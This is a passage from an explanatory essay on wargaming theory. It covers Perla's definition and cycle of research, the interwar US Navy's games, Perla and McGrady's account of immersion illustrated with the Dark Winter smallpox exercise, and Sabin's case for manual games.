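# The theory of wargaming: Perla, McGrady, Sabin and Caffrey on how wargames work

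## 1984 to 1990: Perla's definition of a wargame and the cycle of research

A wargame simulates a conflict without using real forces. The players' decisions shape events, which in turn shape their next decisions. Armed forces use wargames to train officers, teach strategy and study wars that have not happened. Most of the theory is recent work by practitioners: Peter Perla's *The Art of Wargaming* (1990), Perla and ED McGrady's "Why Wargaming Works" (2011), Philip Sabin's *Simulating War* (2012) and Matthew Caffrey's *On Wargaming* (2019). They are about what people learn from a game and how far anyone should rely on it.

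### How a wargame runs

Before play starts, the designers brief the players on a scenario, which covers who is fighting, what led to the conflict and what each side wants. Each player takes a role, such as the commander of a group of warships, and receives the facts that a real commander would have, including the forces on hand and what they can do. Play then proceeds in moves. Each side decides what its forces will do, and a control team works out what results from both sides' decisions, a step called adjudication. The team may rely on written rules, dice, a computer model or its own judgement. It tells each side only what that side could plausibly know, and its reports are sometimes late or wrong, to imitate the confusion of war. The players then use these reports to decide their next move.

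In *An Introduction to Wargaming and Its Uses*, Perla and Barrett (1985) separate seminar games from system games. In a seminar game, the opponents discuss their moves and countermoves, usually with both sides' forces visible, and agree on which forces would meet. In a system game, detailed rules replace the discussion, and the players decide independently. At the time, the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, hosted about 50 games a year of both kinds, some on a computer system with more than 20 separate command centres and some around a conference table.

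In training, a game turns facts into something a student can use. Perla and Barrett give the example of a naval officer who has learned the firing rate of a ship's anti-aircraft missiles, the range of its radar and the speed of a cruise missile that an enemy submarine might launch. The officer may even know that these figures leave less than a minute to react. Commanding the ship in a game, with the missile on its way, shows the officer what it means to have so little time. Games also have a broader educational use, letting officers practise delegating, weighing advice and revising a plan that has stopped working, on a scale that peacetime rarely allows. Perla later called the result synthetic experience.

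When a wargame is used for research, its designers and analysts may gain more from it than its players. A designer has to specify how every kind of force in the game affects every other kind, which quickly exposes gaps in knowledge. Analysts watch the play and afterwards reconstruct why the players made their decisions.

Planners use games too, and this use spread the method beyond Prussia. Perla, Lopez and colleagues (2005) recount in *Gaming the GIG* that wargames became fashionable across the West after the Prussian General Staff used them to prepare for its victories over Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. But planners do not always act on a game's warning. Before 1914 the Russian General Staff gamed its invasion of East Prussia and found that one of its two armies had to march three days before the other to escape a decisive defeat, but it did not change the plan.

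### Perla's complaint and definition

Perla (1951–2024) was a statistician who spent 47 years at the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a research organisation that works for the US Navy. He began studying the Navy's games in 1984. According to CNA, *The Art of Wargaming* grew out of the reports he wrote after watching the Global War Games, a series of very large games at Newport.

In the book, Perla complains that computer simulation displaced wargaming after 1945. Between the world wars, military officers had run the Navy's games and used them for research. In his account, civilian operations researchers then took over. Most were physical scientists who were uneasy with the untidiness of human behaviour, and they built ever larger computer simulations. Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary in 1961, brought in specialists in systems analysis and cost-benefit comparison, whose methods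 "buried wargaming beneath a deluge of mathematical analyses and computer simulations". Perla and colleagues also object that only the programmers could see the assumptions in a computer model, whereas everyone at an open game table could see the assumptions and argue with them.

This history is partisan, since Perla was defending a method. But he did not oppose mathematics, and he also complained that enthusiasts had oversold wargaming as often as its opponents had undervalued it. By 1985 people in the defence world were saying "We proved that in the wargame", and Perla and Barrett thought they had misunderstood what a game can do.

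Answering both complaints required a clear definition of a wargame. At the time people used the word for almost anything that represented war, including computer simulations and manoeuvres with real troops. Perla's definition, which appears in nearly the same words in 1985, 1986 and 1990, is narrower. It requires a model or simulation of warfare in which no actual forces operate. It also requires players on opposing sides, whose decisions change the course of events and who must then respond to the changes.

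The key words in the definition are "players" and "decisions". A simulation without human players is not a wargame, however detailed it is. When the Rand Strategy Assessment Center began replacing human decision makers with artificial intelligence and expert systems in the 1980s, Perla and Barrett doubted that the result was still a true wargame and suggested that it might become a new, related tool. A solitaire game qualifies because the player competes against the mind of the designer. The word "decisions" excludes staged demonstrations, where people are present but their choices make no difference.

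### Campaign analysis and the treatment of chance

Perla and Branting (1986), in *Wargames, Exercises, and Analysis*, set the wargame against its nearest analytical relative, campaign analysis. Analysts begin by laying out a string of engagements. For each one they calculate the expected outcome from mathematical models and from data on the forces. If one side does badly because of a poor choice, they go back, change its strategy and calculate again, until both sides are using something close to their best strategies. Then they run the campaign to its end and report the losses. The finished product can look like the record of a wargame, but the two differ at almost every step:

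| | Campaign analysis | Wargame |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Set beforehand | Depends on the players' decisions |
| Result of an engagement | Usually the average | Usually one random result |
| Mistakes | Analysts go back and correct them | Players get few second chances |
| What to study afterwards | The results | The reasons for the decisions |
| Who takes part | Mostly civilians, with military advice | Mostly officers, in military roles |

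Perla and Branting write that "there are no Chancellorsvilles in campaign analysis". At Chancellorsville in 1863, the Confederate general Robert E. Lee split his outnumbered army in the face of the enemy and won. An analyst looking for near-optimal strategies would probably have corrected Lee's decision, thinking it an error, and would not have had the opposing general lose his nerve.

The same mathematical model can serve both analysis and wargaming, but Perla calls its results outputs of an analysis and inputs to a game. An analyst uses the results as all or part of the answer, while players have to respond to them. If the result is that a ship has sunk, for example, a player now has to do something about it.

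An invented example shows the difference. Two aircraft carriers come under attack, and each has an independent 50% chance of being sunk. The average loss is 2 × 0.5 = 1 carrier. A campaign analysis of the usual kind subtracts one carrier and moves on to the next engagement. In a game, somebody rolls dice for each ship:

- no carrier sinks, with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%
- exactly one sinks, with probability 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%
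- both sink, with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

Suppose the next step is a landing that needs at least one carrier to protect it. The analysis calculates that one carrier survives, so it always finds the landing possible, yet in a quarter of cases no carrier is left. An analyst can fix this by working out the full set of probabilities, and Perla and Branting concede that analysts occasionally do. A computer that ran the attack thousands of times would handle chance far better than any game, but it could not show what an admiral does after losing both carriers with the troops already at sea. Dice matter in a wargame mainly because they put players in situations like this, which they did not plan for. The admiral may turn back, wait for reinforcements or gamble on landing without air cover, and everything later in the campaign depends on that choice.

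Randomness also limits what a game can prove. In ten engagements like the one above, each with a fresh pair of carriers, the losses alone can fall in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different sequences, and the chance that every engagement produces exactly the average loss is 1 in 1,024. The players' choices multiply the possible histories further, and a game follows only one of them. Perla and colleagues call a one-off wargame "a single realization of a complex stochastic process", that is, one draw from a process governed by chance. A side that wins once might have had a one-in-five or a four-in-five chance of winning, and the game gives almost no means of telling which.

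Replaying a game helps less than one might expect, because nobody can change only the dice. The same players remember the first game and behave differently in the second, and new players bring different knowledge. Perla and Barrett also repeat Frederick Thompson's argument, from a 1983 CNA memorandum, against using games as a source of numbers at all. If a game's models are good, an analyst can run them in an office as often as necessary with much less trouble, but if they are bad or of unknown quality, the game's numbers may mislead.

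Perla and Barrett therefore want people to study a game as historians study a campaign. The analyst records the main decisions and the reasons for them, then asks whether those reasons would hold in a real war or came from a quirk of the game. For instance, a poorly designed game might give players far better information than any real commander would get. A weapon that depends on such information would look excellent, and the players would come away believing in it. The risk grows as the game becomes more convincing, and Perla and Barrett think it is greatest for people with little operational experience. They advise players to be sceptical and to demand an explanation whenever events contradict their expectations.

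### Exercises

The third tool is the exercise, in which real forces, such as ships at sea, operate in a hostile environment where the enemy's intentions and the effects of the weapons are simulated. People can therefore use an exercise to measure things they would have to assume in a game, such as how many of a ship's systems are working on a given day or how fast a crew carries out an order.

Exercises are also expensive. Perla and Branting estimate that a wargame takes a few dozen people a few days to play, after months of preparation by a handful. A major exercise may occupy thousands of people, with their ships and aircraft, for weeks, and can cost several orders of magnitude more than a game on the same topic. An exercise runs in real time, but a game about a long war can run ten times faster, and a training game can slow down to give students time to think. Games can also cover levels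 of command up to heads of government, while most exercises stay at the level of ships and battle groups.

Players in a game are also freer to choose. In an exercise, the need to train crews and follow safety rules restricts what commanders may do. Pilots in mock dogfights, for example, must treat a set altitude as the ground.

All three tools share some weaknesses. None of them reproduces the fear of combat, because nobody is shooting, and players know they will be back at their normal posts within weeks. The tools also depend on models and military judgement to decide what weapons do to their targets, and for many modern weapons, little combat data supported either.

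### The cycle of research

Each tool is weak where another is strong, so Perla and Branting propose using them in rotation. They call this the cycle of research. The phrase appears in their February 1986 memorandum, though people usually credit it to the 1990 book.

Their example is whether aircraft carrier groups could operate usefully in a particular sea area against Soviet submarines, a question that mattered to the Navy at the time. Analysis comes first. Analysts model the barriers that the Navy might set up against submarines, the carrier group's own defences and the submarines' ability to attack. They choose a measure of success, such as the probability that the defenders sink a submarine before it fires at a carrier, and vary the assumptions to see which ones change the answer most.

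The Navy then plays a game, perhaps with models adapted from the analysis. Civilians play alongside the commanders who might have to carry out the operation. The players consider a different sort of question, such as whether a government would send carriers there at all, given how the move might look, and how many ships would be available. They also consider what the rules of engagement would allow, whether those rules would change during the crisis, and how an enemy who saw the situation differently would respond. Perla and Branting think the answers can matter more than a sonar's detection range, but they insist that without the sonar figures the game's decisions would be too abstract to be worth much.

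Finally, the fleet practises the operation in the area itself. The exercise gives the analysts measured values to replace their estimates, and it exposes practical problems that neither they nor the players had noticed. The measurements go back into the models, the problems become subjects for games, and the cycle starts again.

Analysis provides the models and data for a game, and helps interpret what an exercise measured. A game shows analysts which of their assumptions about human behaviour were wrong, and gives the fleet new ideas to try. An exercise checks both against real ships and crews. In the 2005 version, Perla and colleagues add history to the cycle by including research on past wars and reconstructions of real events.

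The submarine example is a proposal, and Perla and Branting do not report that anyone had carried it out. They admit that the process has "no magic formula", and they give no rule for what to do when the tools disagree, for instance when an analysis finds a plan sound but the players in a game refuse to follow it.

### The interwar Navy as evidence

Perla and colleagues cite the US Navy between the world wars as proof that the cycle works. They quote the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich, who describes a "Naval Trinity" of the War College, which ran the games; the Bureau of Aeronautics, which was responsible for naval aircraft; and the fleet, which held huge annual exercises at sea called Fleet Problems.

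The games began to deal with aircraft seriously in 1919, when there was little experience to go on. One early finding was that Lanchester's square law fails for carriers. In this model of combat, the power of a battle line grows with the square of the number of ships, so 15 battleships facing 9 have an advantage of 225 to 81. The law fails for carriers because their aircraft strike in a single pulse, while battleships fire in a continuous stream. A carrier's strength depended on how many aircraft it could hold and how quickly it could launch and recover them.

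The Navy needed its first, experimental carrier, the *Langley*, to learn how to do that on a real deck, which a game could not show. Captain Joseph Reeves, a War College graduate, changed how the crew packed aircraft on the deck and sped up flight operations, which some experienced aviators thought dangerous. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX*, all later American carrier operations built on these changes. Exercises also influenced the games. After the Fleet Problem of 1929, Admiral William Pratt wrote in favour of a fast force with a carrier at its centre. When he became head of the Navy the next year, he ordered carriers into offensive roles in both games and exercises.

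The naval analyst Norman Friedman made the fullest study of the games, examining all those that survive from the college's senior course. In *Winning a Future War* (2018), he argues that the games made an "enormous, and perhaps decisive" contribution to the Navy's transformation. The Navy drew on the games in its Fleet Problems, and on experience at sea in writing the games' rules. Games showed that aircraft losses would be very heavy, and before the war the Navy, unlike Japan, set up programmes to train enough pilots. A game in 1933 showed that a fleet steaming straight across the Pacific to the Philippines would fail unless it seized bases on the way, and the head of the Navy had the war plan changed.

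The games also had some influence on ship design. Price (1989), in *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933*, finds that the Navy's war planners drew on War College games and on experience with the first three carriers when they asked that new carriers make at least 32.5 knots. The *Yorktown* and the *Enterprise* came out of those discussions.

The popular account of why the Navy dropped the flying-deck cruiser does not hold up. The ship was a hybrid with guns at the front and a short flight deck behind, and in 1930 the Bureau of Aeronautics wanted eight of them. Krepinevich writes, and Perla and colleagues repeat, that the Navy dropped it because it did so poorly in games and trials at sea. If true, this would be an example of a game stopping a bad idea before anyone had paid for it.

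Archival evidence contradicts this account. Friedman finds that in August 1931 the War College judged the ship of paramount value for scouting and screening. Price writes that the plans were shelved in 1932, after President Hoover halted naval building, and forgotten after the ship's chief advocate, Rear Admiral William Moffett, died in an airship crash in 1933. According to Friedman, the idea survived longer. Reeves, by then commanding the fleet, objected in 1934 that the flight deck was too short, and the Secretary of the Navy formally rejected the ship in March 1935. The Navy dropped the ship because of budgets, the loss of its sponsors and experience at sea, although the gamers had largely supported it.

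Friedman also describes a game between American and British fleets in which each side had three of these cruisers. Five of the six sank. The college's research staff blamed the way the players had used them and still thought the type useful. They may have been right, but a different staff could have read the same game as proof that the ships were too easily sunk.

The interwar case shows that a real institution ran something like the cycle for more than a decade, and that game results informed decisions about plans and ships. It does not show that the games predicted the war. Admiral Chester Nimitz said after the war that players at the college had experienced everything in the Pacific except the kamikaze attacks, but Friedman lists more gaps. No surviving game includes the attack on Pearl Harbor. The players did not account for radar, never analysed a submarine campaign against Japanese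 shipping in detail, and had far more time to think than commanders had in the night battles off the Solomon Islands.

The case also cannot settle how much of the credit belongs to games. An article on the U.S. Naval Institute's blog credits the fleet, "and not the college", with working out how to fight an air war in the Pacific. Perla, Ewell and CNA colleagues still cited the interwar Navy as a demonstration of the cycle's power in *Rolling the Iron Dice* (2019), during a dispute over Pentagon wargaming. The case is reasonable support for using the tools together but much weaker support for games alone, because the Navy used games, exercises and analysis at the same time and their effects can no longer be separated. Comparison with other navies does not help much, since the British had a tactical school that played games too. Comparison within the US Navy is close to impossible, because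 all but one of its admirals had been through the War College and its games by the time the United States entered the war.

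## 2011: Perla and McGrady on why wargames change their players

Some wargames seem to prepare leaders well, and others seem to make no difference. Perla and McGrady (2011) open *Why Wargaming Works* with an example of each. The interwar Navy's games helped to train the commanders who won the war in the Pacific. But the hurricane game that the Federal Emergency Management Agency played in July 2004 did not seem to help it respond to Hurricane Katrina, which struck thirteen months later, in August 2005. (Perla and McGrady make the gap two years.)

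Perla and McGrady think a wargame's power comes mainly from its effect on its players, though they accept that sound facts and good design matter too. Players leave with synthetic experience, which they can draw on in a real crisis even if the crisis looks nothing like the game.

Part of this idea comes from Dietrich Dörner, a German psychologist who studied how people handle complex problems. In *The Logic of Failure*, Dörner argues that handling them well takes wisdom rather than genius, and that people can learn this wisdom by working through many situations in succession and discussing their mistakes, which real life rarely allows. In *So a Wargamer and a Black Swan Walk into a Bar* (2008), Perla combined this argument with the writer Nassim Taleb's idea of the Black Swan, an event that nobody can predict, that has enormous effects, and that people later persuade themselves they could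 have foreseen. Perla reasons that leaders cannot prepare for a particular Black Swan, so they should practise on many different surprises.

The reasoning depends on experience carrying over from one crisis to another. The 2004 game should have been an easy case, since it dealt with the same kind of disaster that followed, but Perla and McGrady never examine what it lacked. Perhaps a game changes only the people in the room, while the response to a hurricane depends on thousands who were not there. Dougherty describes a similar disappointment in *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames*. Pandemic games held before COVID-19 often anticipated events and the policy problems that governments then faced, but they did not guide the response.

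### From reading a story to acting in one

Perla and McGrady begin their explanation with fiction. The words "he picked up the gun and shot" have a plain meaning, but in a novel they can also frighten a reader. The fear isn't in the text, and the reader is in no danger. Literary theorists place such reactions in *l'entre deux*, the "between place", where the story is real to readers for a while and they become less aware of everyday life.

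The poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge called this the suspension of disbelief. People who run games sometimes use the phrase to ask players to accept a weak scenario. Perla and McGrady follow Coleridge in making the suspension of disbelief the author's job, so the designer has failed if players enter a game honestly and still find it unbelievable.

They then draw on a psychological account in which the mind briefly accepts whatever it reads, until a slower process sorts fact from fiction. Players have to act on the events of a game, whereas readers of a novel never have to act on its events and so end up setting them aside. Perla and McGrady conclude that players suspend disbelief twice, first when they enter a role and again when they use that role to build the story.

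The story of a game therefore has two parts. The designers supply the presented narrative, and the players create the constructed narrative by deciding, acting and explaining themselves. The Strategy Bridge's *Wargaming Contested Narratives in an Age of Bewilderment* describes a game that American strategists built on this distinction for Baltic and Nordic officials in Riga.

Dark Winter, a game about a smallpox attack on the United States, shows both parts. Former senior officials played it at Andrews Air Force Base on 22 and 23 June 2001. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and Governor Frank Keating of Oklahoma played himself. The script, *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001), contains most of the presented narrative: briefings, memos, photographs of patients and opening remarks for Nunn and Keating. Players also watched television news clips. In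 his scripted remarks, Keating said he wanted to promise vaccine to all 3.5 million Oklahomans within 72 hours. Minutes later, players learned in a briefing that the national stock was 12 million doses.

The players' response was the constructed narrative. As Barrett (2006) recounts in *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972*, they kept the vaccine for patients' contacts and for health and safety workers, told the public at once, and sent another carrier group to the Persian Gulf.

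Designers differ in how much of the story they leave to the players. In the 2008 paper, Perla describes three approaches, which most games combine. The "Analyst" builds a model and treats the players as one of its parts. The "Artist" writes a story meant to move them. The "Architect" sets up a world and a few key decisions, then lets the players tell the story to one another. Perla thinks surprises work best when they come from the players, who then cannot complain that the control team led them into a trap.

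Novels and films also present stories, but Perla and McGrady list several things that only a game adds. The venue, which may be a map on a table or a suite of rooms, affects who can see and talk to whom. Control makes the story respond to the players. Players also move about, and a designer cannot fully predict who will approach whom.

Players also bring their working relationships into the game. Two officials who are rivals at work may stay guarded, or, because it is "only a game", they may say things they would never say at the office. A designer can use this freedom to expose a real conflict between organisations.

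Finally, players perform. Everyone does this at work to some extent. General George Patton, for example, said that his staff did not need to know when he was acting, as long as he knew. In a game, people have to perform an unfamiliar role without a script. Perla and McGrady argue that to keep this up, players must think as if the game's world were real, and that some of the emotion stays with them afterwards.

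### The evidence for the theory

Players do get absorbed in wargames. In the Swedish Defence University's *Felt like a political thriller* (2025), a participant in a strategy game describes stress so strong that everything except the task faded away. Such reports are common, but they do not show that anyone later made better decisions.

For the claim about belief, Perla and McGrady rely on an experiment they take from the psychologist Richard Gerrig and the literary scholar Norman Holland. Students read one of two passages about George Washington. One described factually how he became the first president, while the other built suspense about whether he would. The students then had to say whether Washington was the first president. Those who had read the suspenseful passage took longer to answer, although they knew the answer. The researchers inferred that the story had made them briefly doubt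 it.

The students may instead have needed time to put aside the reasons for doubt they had just read, without ever believing them. Perla and McGrady call the experiment neurological, but by their description it measured only reaction times. It involved no game, and a short delay is very different from a lasting change in how someone handles a crisis. They admit that the experiment "doesn't prove much" and say only that it fits their own sense of a brief resetting of reality after a good novel or game.

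Perla and McGrady's argument also has an internal problem. They say readers get lost in novels because people check information against reality less when they do not need to act on it. But they also say games are more powerful because readers disbelieve when they cannot act. The first claim implies that players, who must act, should check more carefully than readers and believe less. One could reply that players act inside the game's world, where the game's facts are the right ones to use. An admiral who orders an attack needs to know whether the control team will count the reinforcements, not whether they exist outside the game. That is plausible, but Perla and McGrady cite no experiment comparing players with readers.

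Having to act can also draw players' attention to the rules. In *Gaming the Game*, Frank (2012) studied cadets playing a wargame to learn ground tactics, and describes a "gamer mode" in which players do what wins the game even when it defeats the purpose of the lesson. Cadets slipped in and out of this mode in every session Frank analysed. In it, they were fully engaged with the game rather than the war it was supposed to represent.

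Playing to win can still be worthwhile. Perla recalls a game of InfoChess, a chess variant with rules for deception and reconnaissance, in which the opposing team included a rated chess player. Perla's team, led by the air force colonel John Warden, guessed that this player would treat the game as ordinary chess. They won in three or four moves with Fool's Mate, one of the oldest traps in chess, disguised by the added rules. Perla considered it the best representation he had seen of the mental side of information warfare. This case may differ from that of Frank's cadets because Warden's trick was itself the lesson.

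Perla and McGrady tell the story of President Bill Clinton, who read Richard Preston's *The Cobra Event*, a novel about biological terrorism. According to the journalists Tom Mangold and Jeff Goldberg, the novel affected Clinton more than anything he had learned from official sources. The White House also ran a wargame on the subject in March 1998. Clinton called a special cabinet meeting on 10 April and then asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism.

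The anecdote cannot show what the game contributed, because the novel and the game came at about the same time. Perla and McGrady do not say that Clinton played. If the novel had most of the effect, as Mangold and Goldberg suggest, the case is evidence that stories are powerful, but not that games are more powerful than books. Clinton also asked intelligence experts whether the novel was credible, so he did not accept the story uncritically.

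Later writers on military education have had little more evidence. Roennfeldt (2022), in *Foreword to the Special Issue on Military Exercises and Wargaming*, acknowledges that measuring learning is contentious, and bases the case for games on long tradition, experience and cadets' own evaluations. Roennfeldt also argues that a game may be the best experience available, even if nobody knows exactly how good it is, because cadets can hardly practise in a real war the way medical students practise on real patients.

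### Dark Winter and the sanitary fantasy

If games change people, they can also teach them false things. Perla and McGrady's example is Dark Winter. Its designers assumed the attackers infected 3,000 people and that each patient would infect ten more. By the thirteenth day of the scenario, the players had run out of vaccine and expected 30,000 cases in the second generation, with a tenfold rise in each generation after that. Nunn later told Congress about "simulated shock, stress, and horror" and said the game had convinced him that public health was now a matter of national security.

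Perla and McGrady say the designers simply got the transmission rate wrong. Milton Leitenberg, a critic whose argument appears in Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006), put the historical average at three. The difference grows quickly. If nothing slows the disease, 3,000 cases lead to these numbers of new cases:

| Infected by each patient | 2nd generation | 3rd generation | 4th generation |
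|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 3 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |

According to Barrett, the designers derived their figure from 34 outbreaks that travellers had started in Europe between 1958 and 1973, and they assumed that only 20% of Americans were still immune. They also defended it as a hard choice, since a rate too low could give false assurance and one too high could cause excessive alarm.

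Other estimates vary widely. *Transmission Patterns of Smallpox* (2006), by Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, reviewed 51 outbreaks in post-war Europe and North America. Each first case infected a median of two people, with a range from 0 to 38. Many people in those places had been vaccinated, so the median probably understates the danger to a population without immunity. A study covered in CIDRAP's *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* tried to correct for immunity and estimated four to six infections per case, rising to 10 to 12 in hospitals and among poor, crowded populations.

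On these figures, ten is defensible for the first days, before doctors recognise the disease and isolate patients, but much harder to defend as a rate that continues generation after generation. The players had little chance to notice this. Their briefing included the fact that isolation and vaccination can prevent spread, but it gave no estimate lower than the historical figure of 13 to 20 infections from a single case.

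Barrett criticizes Dark Winter on different grounds, for using the numbers from the European outbreaks but leaving out the social conditions behind them. As a result, players spent their time on vaccine stocks and Iraq and learned little about why some outbreaks grow. The largest European outbreak, in Yugoslavia in 1972, fell mainly on Kosovo, which had 5% of the country's people and 71% of the cases. Its Albanian majority had long suffered discrimination, clinics were poor, and up to 30% of the population was unvaccinated. Even there the disease spread erratically. The man who brought it home infected 11 people, but nobody among the 37 passengers on his bus or in his household of 21.

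The game was also meant to persuade. In *Unprepared*, Lakoff quotes the designers' aim to make senior officials more aware of biological weapons and to prompt action. It seems to have succeeded, since Barrett writes that players' briefings to the vice-president and the national security advisor won support for a proposed national vaccination campaign. But the players' despair was not evidence about smallpox, because it resulted from a number the designers had chosen beforehand.

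Perla and McGrady suggest that a smaller outbreak could have put the players under similar stress, for example one among pregnant women, or one or two unexplained cases that left players to imagine the rest. This would have made the game more accurate. A skilled designer can therefore produce much the same fear at very different levels of danger, so the strength of players' feelings is a poor guide to how much a government should spend.

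Perla and McGrady call a second danger the "sanitary fantasy", the assumption that nothing will go badly wrong and nobody will misbehave. It is harder to detect than a wrong number because the error lies in what the designers leave out. A game about the Iraq war might include alliances, insurgents and the repair of public services but omit anything like the abuse of prisoners by American soldiers at Abu Ghraib, which changed how the Arab world saw the United States. Military games often include a free-thinking enemy team to challenge the plan, but its members have their own blind spots.

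Perla and McGrady treat such events as almost unimaginable, but some of their examples are merely embarrassing, such as weapons that do not work as promised and colleagues who put their own careers first. People in a defence ministry can imagine these, so a sponsor willing to look bad could readily include them in a game.

Perla and McGrady's general advice is to choose scenarios for their consequences and pay less attention to probabilities. This makes sense for training people to cope with shock, but it is risky if sponsors then use the game to set budgets, because a terrifying scenario may be extremely unlikely.

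### Persuasion and reflection

Stephen Downes-Martin, a professor at the Naval War College, raised the most basic objection after reading a draft of the article. He pointed out that Hitler's *Mein Kampf* was also a narrative with a powerful effect on its audience, and argued that wargaming therefore has to become more of a science rather than remain only an art. Perla and McGrady print the objection but do not answer it. They ask designers to be honest about facts and human nature, but nothing in their theory helps a player tell an honest game from a dishonest one, since both work by absorbing the player in the same way.

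McGrady later offered a partial answer in *Getting the Story Right about Wargaming*, published in War on the Rocks, which argues that games are about understanding and ideas, not knowledge or facts. On that view, Dark Winter could help an official understand what rationing vaccine would be like, but it gave its players no basis for conclusions about how fast smallpox spreads.

Players also use stories to persuade one another. Hagen (2022), in *Learning (Better) From Stories*, analysed officer cadets playing a matrix game about peacekeeping. In a matrix game, players propose actions and argue about whether they would work. Hagen found that the cadets used storytelling extensively, and often subtly, to advance their own goals. This is a single case study, but it exposes a weakness in the idea of constructed narrative, because the player whose version of events prevails may just be the best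 storyteller. Hagen recommends that the debrief cover how players told their stories as well as what they decided.

Alme and Hvidsten (2022), in *To Learn or not to Learn*, give the debrief an even larger role. Drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, they distinguish a mode of experience during the game from a mode of reflection afterwards. They argue that things teachers usually see as obstacles to learning are harmless during play and even help players immerse themselves. In their account, learning fails when players do not switch to reflection once the game is over. Their evidence comes from earlier research, interviews and games they ran, so it is suggestive at best.

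Perla would probably agree. The 2008 paper follows Dörner in warning that nobody improves just by playing and that careful discussion afterwards is essential. *Why Wargaming Works* also mentions reflection but gives far more space to immersion. If Alme and Hvidsten are right, immersion is only the first half of the process, and reflection is the second. Bennerstedt and Sjöblom (2026) note in a review of studies on educational wargaming that researchers have paid little attention to reflection.

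### Four limits and three kinds of game

High-engagement games also make reflection difficult. Perla and McGrady concede four limits:

- A scenario can skip ahead by days, but people can make decisions only in real time.
- It is hard to record what happened, and why, in enough detail for a useful review.
- It is hard to explore what would have followed from other decisions, including all the possible mistakes.
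- It is hard to play such a game again, and impossible to repeat it exactly.

The last three weaken the case for synthetic experience, because Dörner's method is to try repeatedly and examine one's mistakes. Perla and McGrady therefore want different kinds of game for different purposes, alongside the analysis and exercises in the cycle of research. They would reserve role-played games for learning how other people behave in a crisis and how it feels to be responsible. They recommend computer games for recording, repeating and reflecting. Computer games suit Dörner's method better than the role-played games that Perla and McGrady most admire.

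Perla and McGrady also want manual games, in which players can see how the rules turn a decision into a result and can change rules they disagree with. The players of Dark Winter did not know the assumptions behind the game's smallpox epidemic. In a manual game, they could have found the assumption that each case infected ten more people, changed it to three, and seen how much the epidemic shrank.

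## 2012 to 2019: Sabin on designing games and Caffrey on their history

Philip Sabin, a military historian at King's College London, taught a master's course in which students designed their own games about past wars. He built the course around the idea that players begin to design a manual game when they change one of its rules. His textbook for the course, *Simulating War* (2012), combines theory and design advice with eight simple games, on subjects from Hannibal's campaigns in Italy to American bombing raids in 1944.

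### Sabin's case for manual games

In *The Continuing Merits of Manual Wargaming*, a 2012 talk, Sabin lists wargaming as one of several ways to model conflict, alongside operational research and game theory. Operational research, also called operational analysis, applies measurement and mathematics to military problems. Game theory is the study of what rational opponents should choose when each one's result depends on the other's choice. Sabin defines a wargame much as Perla does. A wargame uses a mathematical model, as operational research does, and involves opponents, as game theory does, but its opponents are real people, who can misjudge each other.

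The opponents must also be trying to win. In *A Conversation with Wargaming Grandmaster Dr. Phil Sabin*, an interview with Nelson, Sabin describes a British Army game in which one side set a textbook ambush, with tanks hidden in a wood, and waited for an enemy that had gone round the flank. Officers who only talk through a plan can miss this kind of failure because no opponent is planning against them.

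Computers could make these methods harder to tell apart by playing both sides of a game over and over. Sabin (2021), in *What Strategic Wargaming Can Teach Us*, doubts that this would replace human play. He argues that repeated runs mostly show how the model behaves, and that the real world may behave differently. He would rather run several different designs, each flawed, and look for flashes of insight. This is sensible when nobody knows which model is right, although different designers can make the same mistake.

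By 2012, some people thought computers had made maps and counters obsolete. According to GrogNews' *Liveblogging the Special CASL Strategic Wargaming Roundtable featuring Dr Philip Sabin* (2012), Sabin used his talk to answer a book by Roger Smith that treated manual wargaming as "ancient history". He noted, among other practical advantages, that players can see the whole map while looking closely at one part of it, and that a fifty-year-old board game still works. He also argued that manual games can be more accurate, because a publisher can roughly break even on a few hundred copies, while the makers of a computer game that has to sell millions will put entertainment first.

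For Sabin, the decisive advantage of manual games is that players can change the rules. Perla and McGrady also saw this, and Sabin adds that players can do it without knowing how to program. During the Libyan war of 2011, Britain's computer games proved too inflexible for an unexpected conflict, which led to a new manual system, the Rapid Campaign Analysis Toolset.

The Times Higher Education reviewer of *Simulating War* (2012) objects that some wargaming centres have screens as big as game boards, and that designers have long combined manual boards with computer-generated results. A mixed game would keep the map and the conversation, but players would again have to take the results on trust unless the designers published the formulas.

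### Accuracy and playability

Sabin quotes Perla's requirement that a game be playable enough to draw people in and accurate enough not to mislead them. These aims conflict because each added rule may correct an error but takes time to learn and apply, and players looking up rules aren't thinking about the war. A computer can track details as small as each soldier's meals, but a board game designer has to decide what matters and leave out the rest, which Sabin sees as a benefit.

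*Fire and Movement*, one of the eight games, shows how much a designer can get from one rule. A platoon that moves, fires or is hit by enemy fire is "spent" and can do nothing until it recovers, so shooting matters mainly because it stops the enemy from acting. Prufrock (2017) describes playing both sides of a British attack on dug-in Germans. The method that worked was to pin a position with machine guns or mortars, move two platoons next to it and assault with both, but this was slow, and the British lost ten points to three.

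Simple models suit some conflicts better than others. Sabin's best example is the Western Approaches Tactical Unit, which the Royal Navy set up in 1942 to work out how to protect convoys. Its games had to represent the speed, turning circle, visibility and weapons of ships and submarines, all of which the staff knew. Morale had little effect on whether a ship survived, but it matters a great deal on land, and players in games take risks that soldiers would refuse. Sabin is even more doubtful about rules for modern crises, in which militias, reporters, aid agencies and voters all affect the outcome and no game has enough players to represent them.

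Many such games therefore rely on an umpire's judgement instead of rules. This makes them inaccurate in a different way, because umpires are tempted to choose the most likely result every time. If a game contains ten independent events, each with a 90% chance of going as expected, the chance that all ten do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so an umpire who never allows a surprise will usually get at least one of them wrong. Umpires can instead test the players by choosing the worst plausible result, but Sabin warns that the players may then feel like puppets.

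### How *Hell's Gate* turns claims into choices

*Hell's Gate* covers the battle of the Korsun pocket in Ukraine, where Soviet forces encircled a German force in early 1944. The game lasts eight turns, each representing three days, and its map is divided into hexagons ("hexes") that each represent an area about 20 kilometres across.

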